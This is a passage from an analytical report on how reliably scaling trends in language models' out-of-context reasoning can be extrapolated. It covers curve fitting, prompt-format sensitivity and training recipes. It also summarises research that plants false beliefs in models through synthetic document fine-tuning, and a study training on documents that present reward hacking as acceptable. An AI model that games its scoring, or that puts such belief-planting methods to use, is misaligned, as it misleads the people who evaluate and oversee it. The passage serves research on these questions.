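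Lourie and colleagues consider four equally spaced model sizes, with the forecast one step beyond the largest. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the four results, with weights of −½, 0, ½ and 1 from the smallest model to the largest. Any error in the largest model's result therefore carries over to the forecast in full, even though the sizes are well spaced.

### More runs do not remove the problem

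Lourie and colleagues tested whether better measurements at small sizes would solve this. They used pretraining loss, which is far less noisy than accuracy on seven chatbot tasks. They trained 128 models at each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters, with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter fixes before training). They then fitted a curve to the best results at each size and repeated the procedure with independent samples.

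The resulting curves agreed closely near the data and spread apart further out. Most of the difference came from the irreducible error, the loss that remains however large the model becomes. Small models have losses far above the irreducible error, so their results provide little information for estimating it, but it determines almost the entire forecast for a large enough model.

The same study did accurately predict the loss of models with 268 million parameters, eight times the largest size in the fit. It concludes that trends exist even among very small models but are much more reliable near the sizes used in the fit. Zhao and Ren (2026) make the same point with simulated runs in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Uncertainty about a curve's exponent affects predictions more as the logarithmic distance from the tested sizes increases.

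Hyperparameters also affected the trend. Lourie and colleagues could see no trend when they tried only 4 settings at each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

This could matter for the chatbot scores. Berglund and colleagues used the same batch size and learning-rate multiplier for all the GPT-3 models, having chosen settings that worked on an earlier, simpler version of the task. If those settings suited davinci better than ada, the true slope is shallower than 10.5 points. This is only a possibility, because Lourie and colleagues studied pretraining, and fine-tuning may behave differently.

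### Four points cannot choose the curve

This straight line can't be right at every size, because it predicts negative scores below about 34 million parameters and scores above 100% for large enough models. A common fix is to fit the line on the logit scale, where logit(*y*) = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), and then convert the fitted logit *z* back to a score with *y* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The predicted scores then follow an S-shaped curve that stays between 0% and 100%.

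For the GPT-3 scores, the fitted line is *z* = −1.790 + 0.631*x*. At ten times davinci's size, *z* is 0.256, which converts to a score of 56%, with a 95% prediction interval of 12% to 92%. At a hundred times its size, the forecast is 71%, with an interval of 13% to 97%. The straight-line and S-curve forecasts differ considerably, and both are very uncertain.

Other shapes are equally plausible. The second S-curve in the table below levels off at 40%, a ceiling picked by hand after looking at the scores. The last row shows a single jump instead of gradual growth, with models averaging 12% below some threshold and 33% above it.

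| Curve | *R*² | Largest miss (points) | Forecast at ten times davinci | Forecast at a hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.93 | 5.0 | 49% | 60% |
| S-curve from 0% to 100% | 0.86 | 7.1 | 56% | 71% |
| S-curve that levels off at 40% | 0.97 | 2.8 | 39% | 40% |
| One step between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | 0.92 | 4.0 | 33% | 33% |

The curve that fits best forecasts almost no further improvement. Its good fit is no reason to believe that forecast, because its ceiling was chosen to suit the four points. But a ceiling near that level is not absurd. If a larger model scored 100% on the fixed sentence, the calling codes and the antonyms, and the same as davinci on the other four tasks, its average would be 46%. To go higher, it would have to improve on tasks where davinci scored 10% or less, and the existing scores are little help in predicting when that would happen.

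Estimating the ceiling from the data instead of choosing it does not help. The ceiling would be a third parameter, leaving one degree of freedom, for which the multiplier in the NIST table is 12.71. A flexible curve with four parameters would leave no degrees of freedom. It could pass exactly through all four scores, leaving no misses from which to calculate an interval.

Theory narrows the choice only a little. According to Zhao and Ren, loss follows a power law only in a middle range of training data. With very little data, the loss stays near the level of a best guess, and with a great deal it approaches the irreducible floor. They add that nonlinear scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. If an answer counts as correct only when all five of its words are right, and errors are independent, a model that gets each word right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 80% per word the score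 is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. The chatbot tasks also use all-or-nothing marking, so an apparent threshold in their scores need not reflect a sudden change in the model.

The choice of curve can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals at a stable scale. The "pre-norm" design did better at the sizes they tested. The "post-norm" design appeared to overtake it at larger sizes when they fitted each design with its own irreducible error, but not when they required both to share the same one. Both fits predicted the held-out size about equally well, so they could not tell from the data which was right.

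### Loss extrapolates well when there are many controlled runs

None of this means that extrapolation is hopeless. Developers routinely predict the pretraining loss of large models from small ones, often with the Chinchilla formula, named after a DeepMind study:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training text and *E* the irreducible error. The other letters are constants that the researcher estimates from the runs.

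*Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. It varied model size and data in regular steps and kept the rest of the training method consistent. It measured loss in bits per character, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each character of unseen text. Its prediction for a model with 25.1 billion parameters, well beyond the range of the fit, was off by 0.47%.

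Predictions were still less accurate when they extrapolated further. When Li and colleagues fitted the trend to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, the error for models with 6.4 billion was 0.60%. Including models of up to 5.4 billion cut it to 0.06%. With a thousand runs, they could also tell that the choice of formula mattered. Across the same extrapolation targets, their own formula had an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

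*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) compared formulas across nine datasets, four of its own and five published by others. One test left out the runs that used the most compute, about a tenth of the total, and predicted the loss of those runs from the rest. On small models trained on children's stories, three existing formulas had typical errors of about 8%, 18% and 39%. Bryant and Liu's new formula, which allows for overfitting, was the most accurate in 16 of 18 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was on the children's stories. Bryant and Liu declined to draw conclusions from narrow differences on their smallest dataset, which had 35 runs, far more data than a forecaster has with four GPT-3 scores.

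Accuracy can extrapolate well too. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, trained models that match images with text, using 15 model configurations and 11 amounts of data. They fitted the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, with a curve that allows for both a starting plateau and a final floor:

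*error* = *A*(*C* + *B*)^(−*α*) + *E*

where *C* is training compute. For a larger model that another group had already trained, the curve predicted an accuracy of 79.6%, with a 95% interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. The reported accuracy was 79.2%. The match is slightly less clean than it looks, because the other group had repeated its training data about nine times, whereas the forecast assumed little or no repetition. The interval also covers uncertainty in the fitted curve only, without the extra term for one new model's deviation.

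*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models (2025)* does include that variation. It uses results for many models from two public leaderboards to give 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores, and nearly all of the intervals contained the model's actual score. Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, two difficult reasoning benchmarks, were wider. The width came mainly from real variation between models, and errors in estimating the trend added little.

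For GPT-3 the balance is reversed. At ten times davinci's size, about 65% of the variance in the prediction comes from uncertainty about where the line is. If fitting hundreds of models had given the same line and the same scatter of 4.2 points, the 95% interval would shrink from 19%–80% to about 41%–57%. So if a straight line is the right shape, most of the uncertainty in the chatbot forecast comes from having so few models and isn't inherent to out-of-context reasoning.

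Forecasting loss and converting it into a chatbot score does not get around the shortage. Even with a perfect forecast of a larger GPT-3 model's loss, the forecaster would still have to estimate the conversion from the same four chatbot scores. Lourie and colleagues offer some support for using loss, since models trained on the same data had similar abilities whenever they had the same loss, even if their size or design differed. But ability does not always rise predictably, or even consistently, as loss falls, and the relationship changes with the training data. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Loss trends can also change when developers change their methods, as the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026 illustrates.

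## Check whether the trend survives other prompts and tasks

The 49% forecast for a GPT-3 model ten times the size of davinci depends on one wording of the test prompt and one set of seven tasks. Berglund and colleagues also published scores for six other prompt formats and for each task separately, so we can redo the forecast with a different prompt or a different selection of tasks.

### Seven ways to ask the same question

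The default format, "Simple v2", begins: Pangolin is given the input "What's the weather like?" The chatbot's name and a colon follow on a new line, and the model continues from there. "Simple v1" replaces the words "Pangolin is given the input" with the label "Input". "Python" presents the question as a line of code, print( Pangolin("What's the weather like today?") ), and the model fills in the output.

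Two formats are named for chain of thought (CoT). "Weak CoT" includes the question "How would Pangolin respond to this?" "Strong CoT" copies the layout of the demonstrations in the fine-tuning data, with a space for the chatbot's reasoning before its reply. The last two formats are Weak CoT and Python preceded by a worked example in which another chatbot behaves as described.

The table gives the published scores and our own straight-line fit to each row, made in the same way as for the default prompt. The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in model size, and the forecast is for a model ten times the size of davinci.

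| Format | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | Slope | Forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CoT | 14% | 18% | 20% | 42% | 10.4 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| Simple v2 (default) | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% | 10.5 | 49% | 19% to 80% |
| Weak CoT | 9% | 14% | 19% | 34% | 9.2 | 43% | 35% to 51% |
| Simple v1 | 9% | 13% | 16% | 29% | 7.4 | 36% | 25% to 46% |
| Python | 0% | 1% | 7% | 19% | 7.4 | 26% | 13% to 39% |
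| Weak CoT with worked example | 5% | 7% | 3% | 8% | 0.8 | 8% | 0% to 26% |
| Python with worked example | 3% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1.0 | 5% | 0% to 19% |

Berglund and colleagues state that scaling is robust to the choice of prompt, based on the five formats without a worked example. They are right about the direction, since scores rise at every step up in model size in all five, and davinci scores highest in all seven formats. But this is weaker support than five separate confirmations would be, because every format was tested on the same four models.

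The size of the trend is much less robust. The forecast ranges from 26% to 50% among the five formats, and the worked examples extend the range down to 5%. Much of the difference comes from the overall level of the scores. Simple v1 and Python, for example, have the same slope, but their forecasts are 10 points apart. The interval for a single format doesn't cover this uncertainty. Most of the interval for Weak CoT lies above the top of the interval for Python.

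Berglund and colleagues added the worked examples as a hint that the model should act on the descriptions, but davinci's score fell from 34% to 8% with Weak CoT and from 19% to 5% with Python. The model may have imitated the chatbot in the example instead of recalling the one in the question, though this is a guess. It is reasonable to leave out a hint that lowers the score, but anyone who does so has decided after seeing the results and should report the wider range as well.

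A better reason to set aside Strong CoT, which has the highest forecast, is that it lets the model write that it is a German-speaking model and must respond in German before answering. That is reasoning in the context, so a success doesn't count as out-of-context reasoning under the definition used here. Weak CoT was also meant to encourage written reasoning. Berglund and colleagues read ten samples per task from the formats that weren't, and found no written reasoning in them. Simple v2 (forecast 49%), Simple v1 (36%) and Python (26%) therefore fit the definition best.

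### Some of the scatter belongs to the prompt

The default format put curie 5 points above the fitted line. With Strong CoT, curie is 5 points below it. Curie can't be both better and worse than its size suggests, so at least part of its deviation must come from how well a particular format suits it. The equation for a model's score needs another term for this:

*y*ᵢₚ = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ log₁₀ *N*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢₚ + *e*ᵢₚ

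Here *p* is the prompt format, *u*ᵢ is the deviation that model *i* shows in every format, and *v*ᵢₚ is the part that appears only in format *p*. Averaging over formats shrinks *v*ᵢₚ but does not change *u*ᵢ.

Averaged over the five formats without a worked example, the four models score 8%, 12%, 18% and 32%. A line fitted to these averages has a slope of 9.0 points and gives a forecast of 41%, with a 95% prediction interval of 33% to 48% (own calculation). This interval is much narrower than 19% to 80%, and some of the improvement is probably real. But the estimated scatter is now only 1.0 point, and with two degrees of freedom the true scatter could be from 0.5 to 6 points. The interval also applies only to the average of these five formats. Their separate forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the forecast for a sixth format could easily be quite different.

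### The two-hop version depends even more on the prompt

In the two-hop version, where the prompt uses an alias instead of the chatbot's name, most scores were close to zero in every format. Answering in German was the exception, particularly with Simple v1. When Berglund and colleagues left the German task out of the average, only Simple v2 and Weak CoT scored above zero, and with Weak CoT only the largest model improved. A forecaster could therefore find growth or no growth depending on the format.

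The German result also shows that a score of zero is not a reliable sign that a model lacks an ability. In the easier one-hop version, all four GPT-3 models scored 0% on German with Simple v2, yet GPT-3 models answered most of the German questions correctly in the harder version with a different format. The two versions used different fine-tuning sets, so the format may not be the whole explanation.

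### Two tasks account for most of the GPT-3 trend

The next table breaks down the default-format scores by task. The published GPT-3 figures are rounded to the nearest 10%, so their averages differ slightly from those used earlier. The averages are this report's own calculations.

| Task | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | LLaMA-1 7B | LLaMA-1 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed sentence | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 76% | 98% |
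| Give the antonym | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% | 51% | 31% |
| Give the calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge the sentiment | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Extract the name | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Answer in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Average of all seven** | 10% | 13% | 29% | 36% | 22% | 23% |
| **Average without the fixed sentence** | 2% | 2% | 18% | 25% | 13% | 11% |

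Only the fixed-sentence task improves at every step from ada to davinci. The antonym and calling-code tasks rise from zero in the two smaller models to 60% or 70% in davinci, and together they account for almost three quarters of the average gain from ada to davinci. Without them, the averages would be 14%, 18%, 24% and 24%, with no improvement from curie to davinci. The German and incorrect-answer tasks stay at zero, and the sentiment task rises and then falls.

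The fixed-sentence task is an odd test of reasoning because a model can pass it by learning to associate the word "Quokka" with one sentence, which is closer to recalling a description than to acting on it. Even ada passes 60% of the time. Leaving the task out lowers the forecast for a GPT-3 model ten times davinci's size from 49% to about 36%, but the trend remains clear.

In LLaMA-1, leaving out that task turns the one-point rise from the smaller model to the larger into a fall from 13% to 11%. Leaving out the sentiment task also produces a fall, but leaving out any one of the other five does not. The smaller model scores higher on four of the seven tasks, including antonyms, where it leads by 20 points.

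The two LLaMA-1 models are too close in size to confirm or refute the trend that out-of-context reasoning grows with model size. The larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one, so even at the GPT-3 slope, we would expect a gain of only about 3 points.

### The replication on other tasks

Berglund and colleagues chose their original tasks ad hoc, so they repeated the experiment with entirely different tasks. They started from Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks, and removed tasks with long inputs. They then tested curie with the instructions in the prompt, dropped the tasks it did badly on, and kept its best task in each remaining category. After removing tasks whose inputs gave away the instructions, they had ten. The fine-tuning data included demonstrations for two of these, chosen because their demonstrations raised out-of-context accuracy the most.

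Scores again rose with size. This is the best evidence that the direction of the trend isn't an accident of the fixed sentence or the calling codes. It is weaker evidence about the slope, because the selection favoured tasks that a model with 6.7 billion parameters could already do when told how. This leaves out abilities that only appear in larger models, and picking curie's best scores also favours tasks on which it scored well by chance. The second set of tasks also adds no models, so the problem of *u*ᵢ remains.

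### How common such reversals are

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. The other 28 got worse, changed direction, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

They also compared results on ten tasks from two research groups whose models were trained on some of the same data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's scores followed a clean trend while the other's rose and fell. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in the other group's results, which covered a wider range. The comparison of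 LLaMA-1 7B with 13B also covers too narrow a range of losses.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It argues that no simple family of curves can describe every task, and instead trains a neural network to predict future accuracy from a model's earlier results. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. But it learned from many public model checkpoints, and no comparable collection exists for out-of-context reasoning.

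Prompt format can matter a great deal on ordinary benchmarks too. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. Whether a change of format reverses a comparison of sizes seems to depend on how far apart the models' scores are. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images in 48 formats, which differed only in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. Gemma-3 27B averaged 11 points more than Gemma-3 4B and beat it in every format. Qwen2.5-VL 32B averaged only 3 points more than the 7B version and scored lower in 7 formats. The chatbot scores fit this pattern. davinci beats ada in every format, but LLaMA-1 13B's lead of about one point disappears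 with a small change in the test.

### Some of the sensitivity may come from grading

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid grading exaggerates the effect of prompts. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with standard automatic scoring. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, and human graders largely agreed with the judge.

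Grading could explain part of the spread in the chatbot scores. In the name-extraction task, for example, a reply counted as correct only if it began with the name or put the name in quotation marks. A format that led the model to write "The name is Sarah" would have scored zero. But a calling code counted as correct anywhere in the reply, so grading is unlikely to explain the whole spread. Regrading the replies to all seven formats with a judge model would show how much of it comes from grading.

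There is also reason to expect newer models to be less sensitive to the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and that models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive than base models. All the GPT-3 models in the chatbot experiment were base models. However, Qin and colleagues measured changes in how words in the prompt combine to influence the output, which can occur even when the answer stays the same. Rosenthal and colleagues found that accuracy varied more across formats for the larger Gemma-3 model than for the smaller one.

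### Choosing a prompt after seeing the scores

A researcher who tries several formats and reports the best one will usually overstate the score, because the best format wins partly by luck. In a scaling study this can also distort the slope. Suppose five formats are equally good on average, but each shifts a given model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the researcher picks the format in which davinci does best, davinci's score is inflated by 4.7 points on average, but the smaller models' scores are not. Davinci's score has a weight of 1.23 in the forecast for a model ten times its size, so the forecast is too high by 5.7 points, and the slope by 1.8 points per tenfold increase in size.

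Choosing the best format separately for each model doesn't solve this. It would give a forecast of 53% for GPT-3, higher than any single format gives (own calculation).

Berglund and colleagues chose Simple v2 because it was simple, didn't encourage the model to recite descriptions, and scored better than Simple v1. Only the third reason depends on the scores, and it is selection of the kind just described. The two formats' forecasts differ by 13 points. The researchers also refined Weak CoT by testing wordings on a set of test questions. Readers can see the problem because the researchers disclosed all of this and published every format's scores.

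Such selection is probably common. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search, and found that most had published scores above their median score across plausible prompts. According to the paper, this need not be deliberate, since developers may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on maths and law questions. Scoring the chosen prompt on the same questions used to choose it overstated the result by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, relative to a reference calculated from many random splits. Their own method repeatedly splits the questions in half, weights the prompts by their scores on one half and measures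 the result on the other. It came within 0.2 points of the reference on average.

Testing on new questions corrects for luck with the original ones, but a prompt format may suit davinci on any set of questions and still not suit the next model. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets. Better prompts can either steepen or flatten a trend, so a forecaster can't correct for this by assuming one direction. *PRIME* (2026), a study of algorithmic problems, found that an optimised prompt narrowed the gap between small and large models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that the best prompt could narrow the gap between models or widen it.

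### Reporting every format

A scaling study should therefore choose its prompt formats before anyone sees a score, run every model on all of them, and publish all the results. The formats should include additions that seem harmless, since even meaningless filler numbers after a question can change a score. The average over formats is a sensible main figure, but the study should also report the forecast from each format to show the spread. Likewise, it should report the average over all tasks and the averages with each task left out in turn.

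How much the spread matters depends on what the forecast is about. If it is about scores on the seven original tasks with Simple v2, as in the earlier question about LLaMA-1 65B, only scores in that format determine the answer, and the other formats mainly help check curie's odd result. If it is about the underlying ability, the uncertainty includes the range of 26% to 50% across formats that all seemed reasonable beforehand.

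Researchers can also vary the prompt on purpose. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models different amounts of help, for example by showing them the first part of a worked solution. They then fitted accuracy to model size and help together:

*accuracy* = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) *σ*(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃))

Here *C* is the logarithm of model size or training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *F* is the score of models too weak to show any progress, *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and the *β*s are fitted constants. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Small models that score nothing without help still help fit the curve, because they score something when given it. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median forecasting error fell from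 21 points to 4.3.

For tasks like answering in German, where every GPT-3 model scored zero in the default format, the prompt could reveal more and more of Pangolin's description until the models began to succeed. But a model that sees part of the description is reasoning partly from its context, so only scores with none of the description in the prompt measure out-of-context reasoning. A forecast of those scores would depend on extra help from the prompt and extra model size remaining interchangeable as that help shrinks to nothing. The chatbot experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since the ratio between scores with and without the description in the prompt followed no consistent pattern across the four models.

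## Check how the facts were put into training

Every GPT-3 model used for the 49% forecast learned about the chatbots from the same documents, which consisted of 300 wordings of each description and demonstrations of three chatbots that were not part of the test. With other documents about the same chatbots, davinci's score can fall from 37% to about zero. A scaling study measures ability under one training setup, so a forecaster has to ask whether the slope would differ under another.

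### Paraphrases and demonstrations

Berglund and colleagues first tried the simplest method, fine-tuning davinci on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot. They made up to five passes through the data in case the model needed repetition to learn the facts. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and one pass worked better than five.

They then replaced the copies with paraphrases, because real training data would state the same fact in many ways. They wrote five versions of each description by hand, asked ChatGPT for more in batches of 30, and discarded any that lacked a required word such as "German". One paraphrase was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They also checked that no paraphrase showed a chatbot doing its task. Davinci's score rose to 17%, and adding 50 demonstrations for each of the three other chatbots raised it to 37%.

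Each demonstration also contained a line of reasoning. For example, a chatbot called Oryx "thinks" that it is Oryx and so must respond in French, then replies in French. The model therefore saw 150 examples of a chatbot acting on its description. None involved a tested task, and their layout differed from the default test prompt's.

Another test varied the share of paraphrases but kept the fine-tuning set the same size, so any gain came from varied wording rather than more data. When the set included demonstrations but only repeated the same descriptions, accuracy was about 0%. With 10% paraphrases, it was already significantly above the 2% baseline. That 10% is about 30 wordings per chatbot, if the researchers spread them evenly.

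Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on a fine-tuning set made up almost entirely of chatbot documents. They mixed in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-3's pretraining data. Accuracy dropped slightly when web text made up 35% of the set, and the total drop was still modest when web text made up 80%. This is reassuring, but a set in which one document in five is about ten chatbots is very unlike a pretraining corpus.

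### What the missing sizes could show

Davinci is the only model named in the paraphrase experiments, and no model size is given for the web-text experiment. The slope of 10.5 points comes from the full recipe, with both paraphrases and demonstrations. The published scores still limit how steep the slope could be under the other recipes. No model can score below zero, so if davinci scores 17% and no smaller model beats it, the fitted line is steepest when the two smallest models score 0% and curie matches davinci. The limits in the table are this report's own calculations.

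| Recipe | Davinci's score | Slope (points per tenfold increase in size) |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence repeated | at most 6% | at most 2.5 |
| One sentence repeated, with demonstrations | about 0% | about 0 |
| 300 paraphrases | 17% | at most 7.1 |
| 300 paraphrases, with demonstrations | 37% | 10.5 (measured) |

Noise aside, the slope in percentage points must therefore depend on the recipe. The logit scale has no such limit, because a score of 0% corresponds to negative infinity, so the slope without demonstrations could even be steeper on that scale.

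There is also some direct evidence that large models need less data than small ones, both to recall the descriptions and to act on them. A study with little data would therefore find that model size affects both recall and action, while one with enough data for even the smallest model to recall the descriptions would find that size mainly affects action.

Recall doesn't seem to need paraphrases. In a separate experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned davinci, without paraphrases, on contradictory descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources. For 40 of the chatbots, further documents agreed with one source or the other, which showed how reliable each was. When asked about the remaining 20, the model gave the more reliable source's description in 92% to 100% of cases, provided that source had been right at least 75% of the time. In the other chatbot experiment, paraphrases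 probably helped the model go from knowing a description to following it.

### Facts learned in one direction

Whether the trend appears at all can depend on the order of words in the training documents. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". They invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact, with the name and description always in the same order. Given the description, davinci could supply the name 96.7% of the time if the documents had put the description first, but 0% of the time if they had put the name first.

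The researchers then tested all four GPT-3 sizes with three seeds each. They compared the probability each model gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the same dataset. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. In 11 of them, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random name, but all the runs used the same 30 facts, so this may be due to the particular names.

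A flat trend across four models is no more certain than a rising one. A line fitted to the published log-probabilities, assuming natural logarithms, suggests that the correct name's relative probability grows by a factor of 1.13 for each tenfold increase in model size, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.84 (own calculation). That is compatible with a slow improvement that would not yet produce correct answers. Still, the contrast with the chatbot experiment is striking, because both experiments fine-tuned the same four base models with paraphrases, through the same company's service.

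Berglund and colleagues tried to get models to reverse facts learned in training. They varied the training settings, enlarged the dataset from about 3,000 to 40,000 documents, and included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that facts are reversible, but none of these changes helped. A related test used instructions such as "Answer with *X* when you see *Y*" on LLaMA-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. All of them scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. The models can reverse a fact if it is in the prompt.

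They tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A so that it leads to B, without necessarily making B lead back to A. If so, reversal should depend on how the model is trained, and some evidence supports this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next word. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became much better at reversing facts. They argue that ordinary training leaves models with the reversal problem even after trillions of words, because so many facts are rare. A developer who adopted such a method could produce a model that scores far above any trend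 line fitted to earlier models, without making it larger.

### Combining new facts with old ones

The contrast that Balesni and colleagues found between invented and familiar facts is another reason to be cautious about training recipes. The models failed to combine two invented facts, such as Russ's marriage to Hay and Hay's birth in Showing, even with training designed to help. The training data covered 693 such chains and gave each question and answer in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, it also included the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning, to teach the models how to combine facts. The models still scored at chance on the other 243.

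The researchers also added a training objective that rewarded Llama 3 8B for representing the intermediate person, Hay, partway through its layers. The model learned to do this for the chains in its training data, but not for new ones.

In the much simpler half-invented version, Llama 3 8B learned only facts like "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and had to answer questions about Scala from what it already knew. It recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. If all its correct answers were to questions for which it knew the old fact, it answered about three in ten of those questions correctly (own calculation).

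For the half-invented version, the researchers used no paraphrases and instead trained for several passes with a carefully chosen learning rate. So paraphrasing isn't necessary for every kind of out-of-context reasoning, though it was for the chatbots. In preliminary tests, neither paraphrasing nor the learning rate nor the number of passes explained the gap between the two versions.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because the model learns to produce "Hay" as the answer to one question and to read it as the subject of another, and the internal forms may not match. As they acknowledge, this doesn't explain why Scala works. They also tested the half-invented version on only one model, so a forecaster can't tell how results change with model size. Fully invented facts could begin to combine at quite different sizes from half-invented ones, if they ever do.

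### Which documents make a fact usable

More recent work has varied the documents much more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on news articles, textbook passages and other texts that another model has written as if some claim were true. They usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim they used was that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

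One comparison held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of a single description. Extra variety made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but it helped a great deal on questions that required using the claim indirectly, such as estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining ovens. Some of these indirect questions let the model write out its working, so they are not pure tests of out-of-context reasoning. Still, the results suggest that tests that train a model on 300 paraphrases of one sentence may understate what it could do with the same fact in more varied documents.

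The documents worked better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another, even if they looked artificial. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no noticeable difference. This fits with the finding that davinci favored the reliable news source, since its training data contained evidence of which source was right, not just a reputable name.

The amount of data was also very different from the chatbot experiment. Models typically began to believe false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and the least plausible claims needed more. Those claims contradicted what the model already knew, whereas nothing in pretraining contradicts the existence of Pangolin. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps worked about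 as well as using more unique documents. But for one implausible claim, cutting the unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the model's stated belief from 80% to 50%.

Slocum and colleagues also compared Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using six claims. Belief in the claims changed little with size on open-ended questions, where it was already near the maximum. It rose with size on multiple-choice questions and when the model had to choose between a true and a false account. None of these measures requires much reasoning from the claim. The researchers had developed the recipe on Llama 3 70B, which had the highest scores, so part of the rise may be because the recipe suits large models.

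A model may also state a claim that doesn't govern its other behaviour or that it easily abandons when challenged, and a test of recall alone would miss this. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming badly behaved in general, but it did not. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried training models to believe whatever a marked part of the prompt stated. Under repeated objections, the models abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs instilled by ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

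### Exposure during pretraining

If fine-tuning is an unreliable guide, a researcher can control pretraining itself, as Karmim and colleagues did with invented biographies. Their models combined facts about a person only if that person had already appeared in texts that combined facts, and the form of those texts mattered as much as their presence.

On their own, texts that named the intermediate person, such as a sentence giving X's friend as Y and then Y's birthday, left two-hop accuracy at 2%. Texts that gave the birthday of X's friend without naming Y raised it to 54%, and the same information as bare triples raised it to 71%. A mixture of all these kinds of text gave the best result for these GPT-2 models, 76%. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining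 facts.

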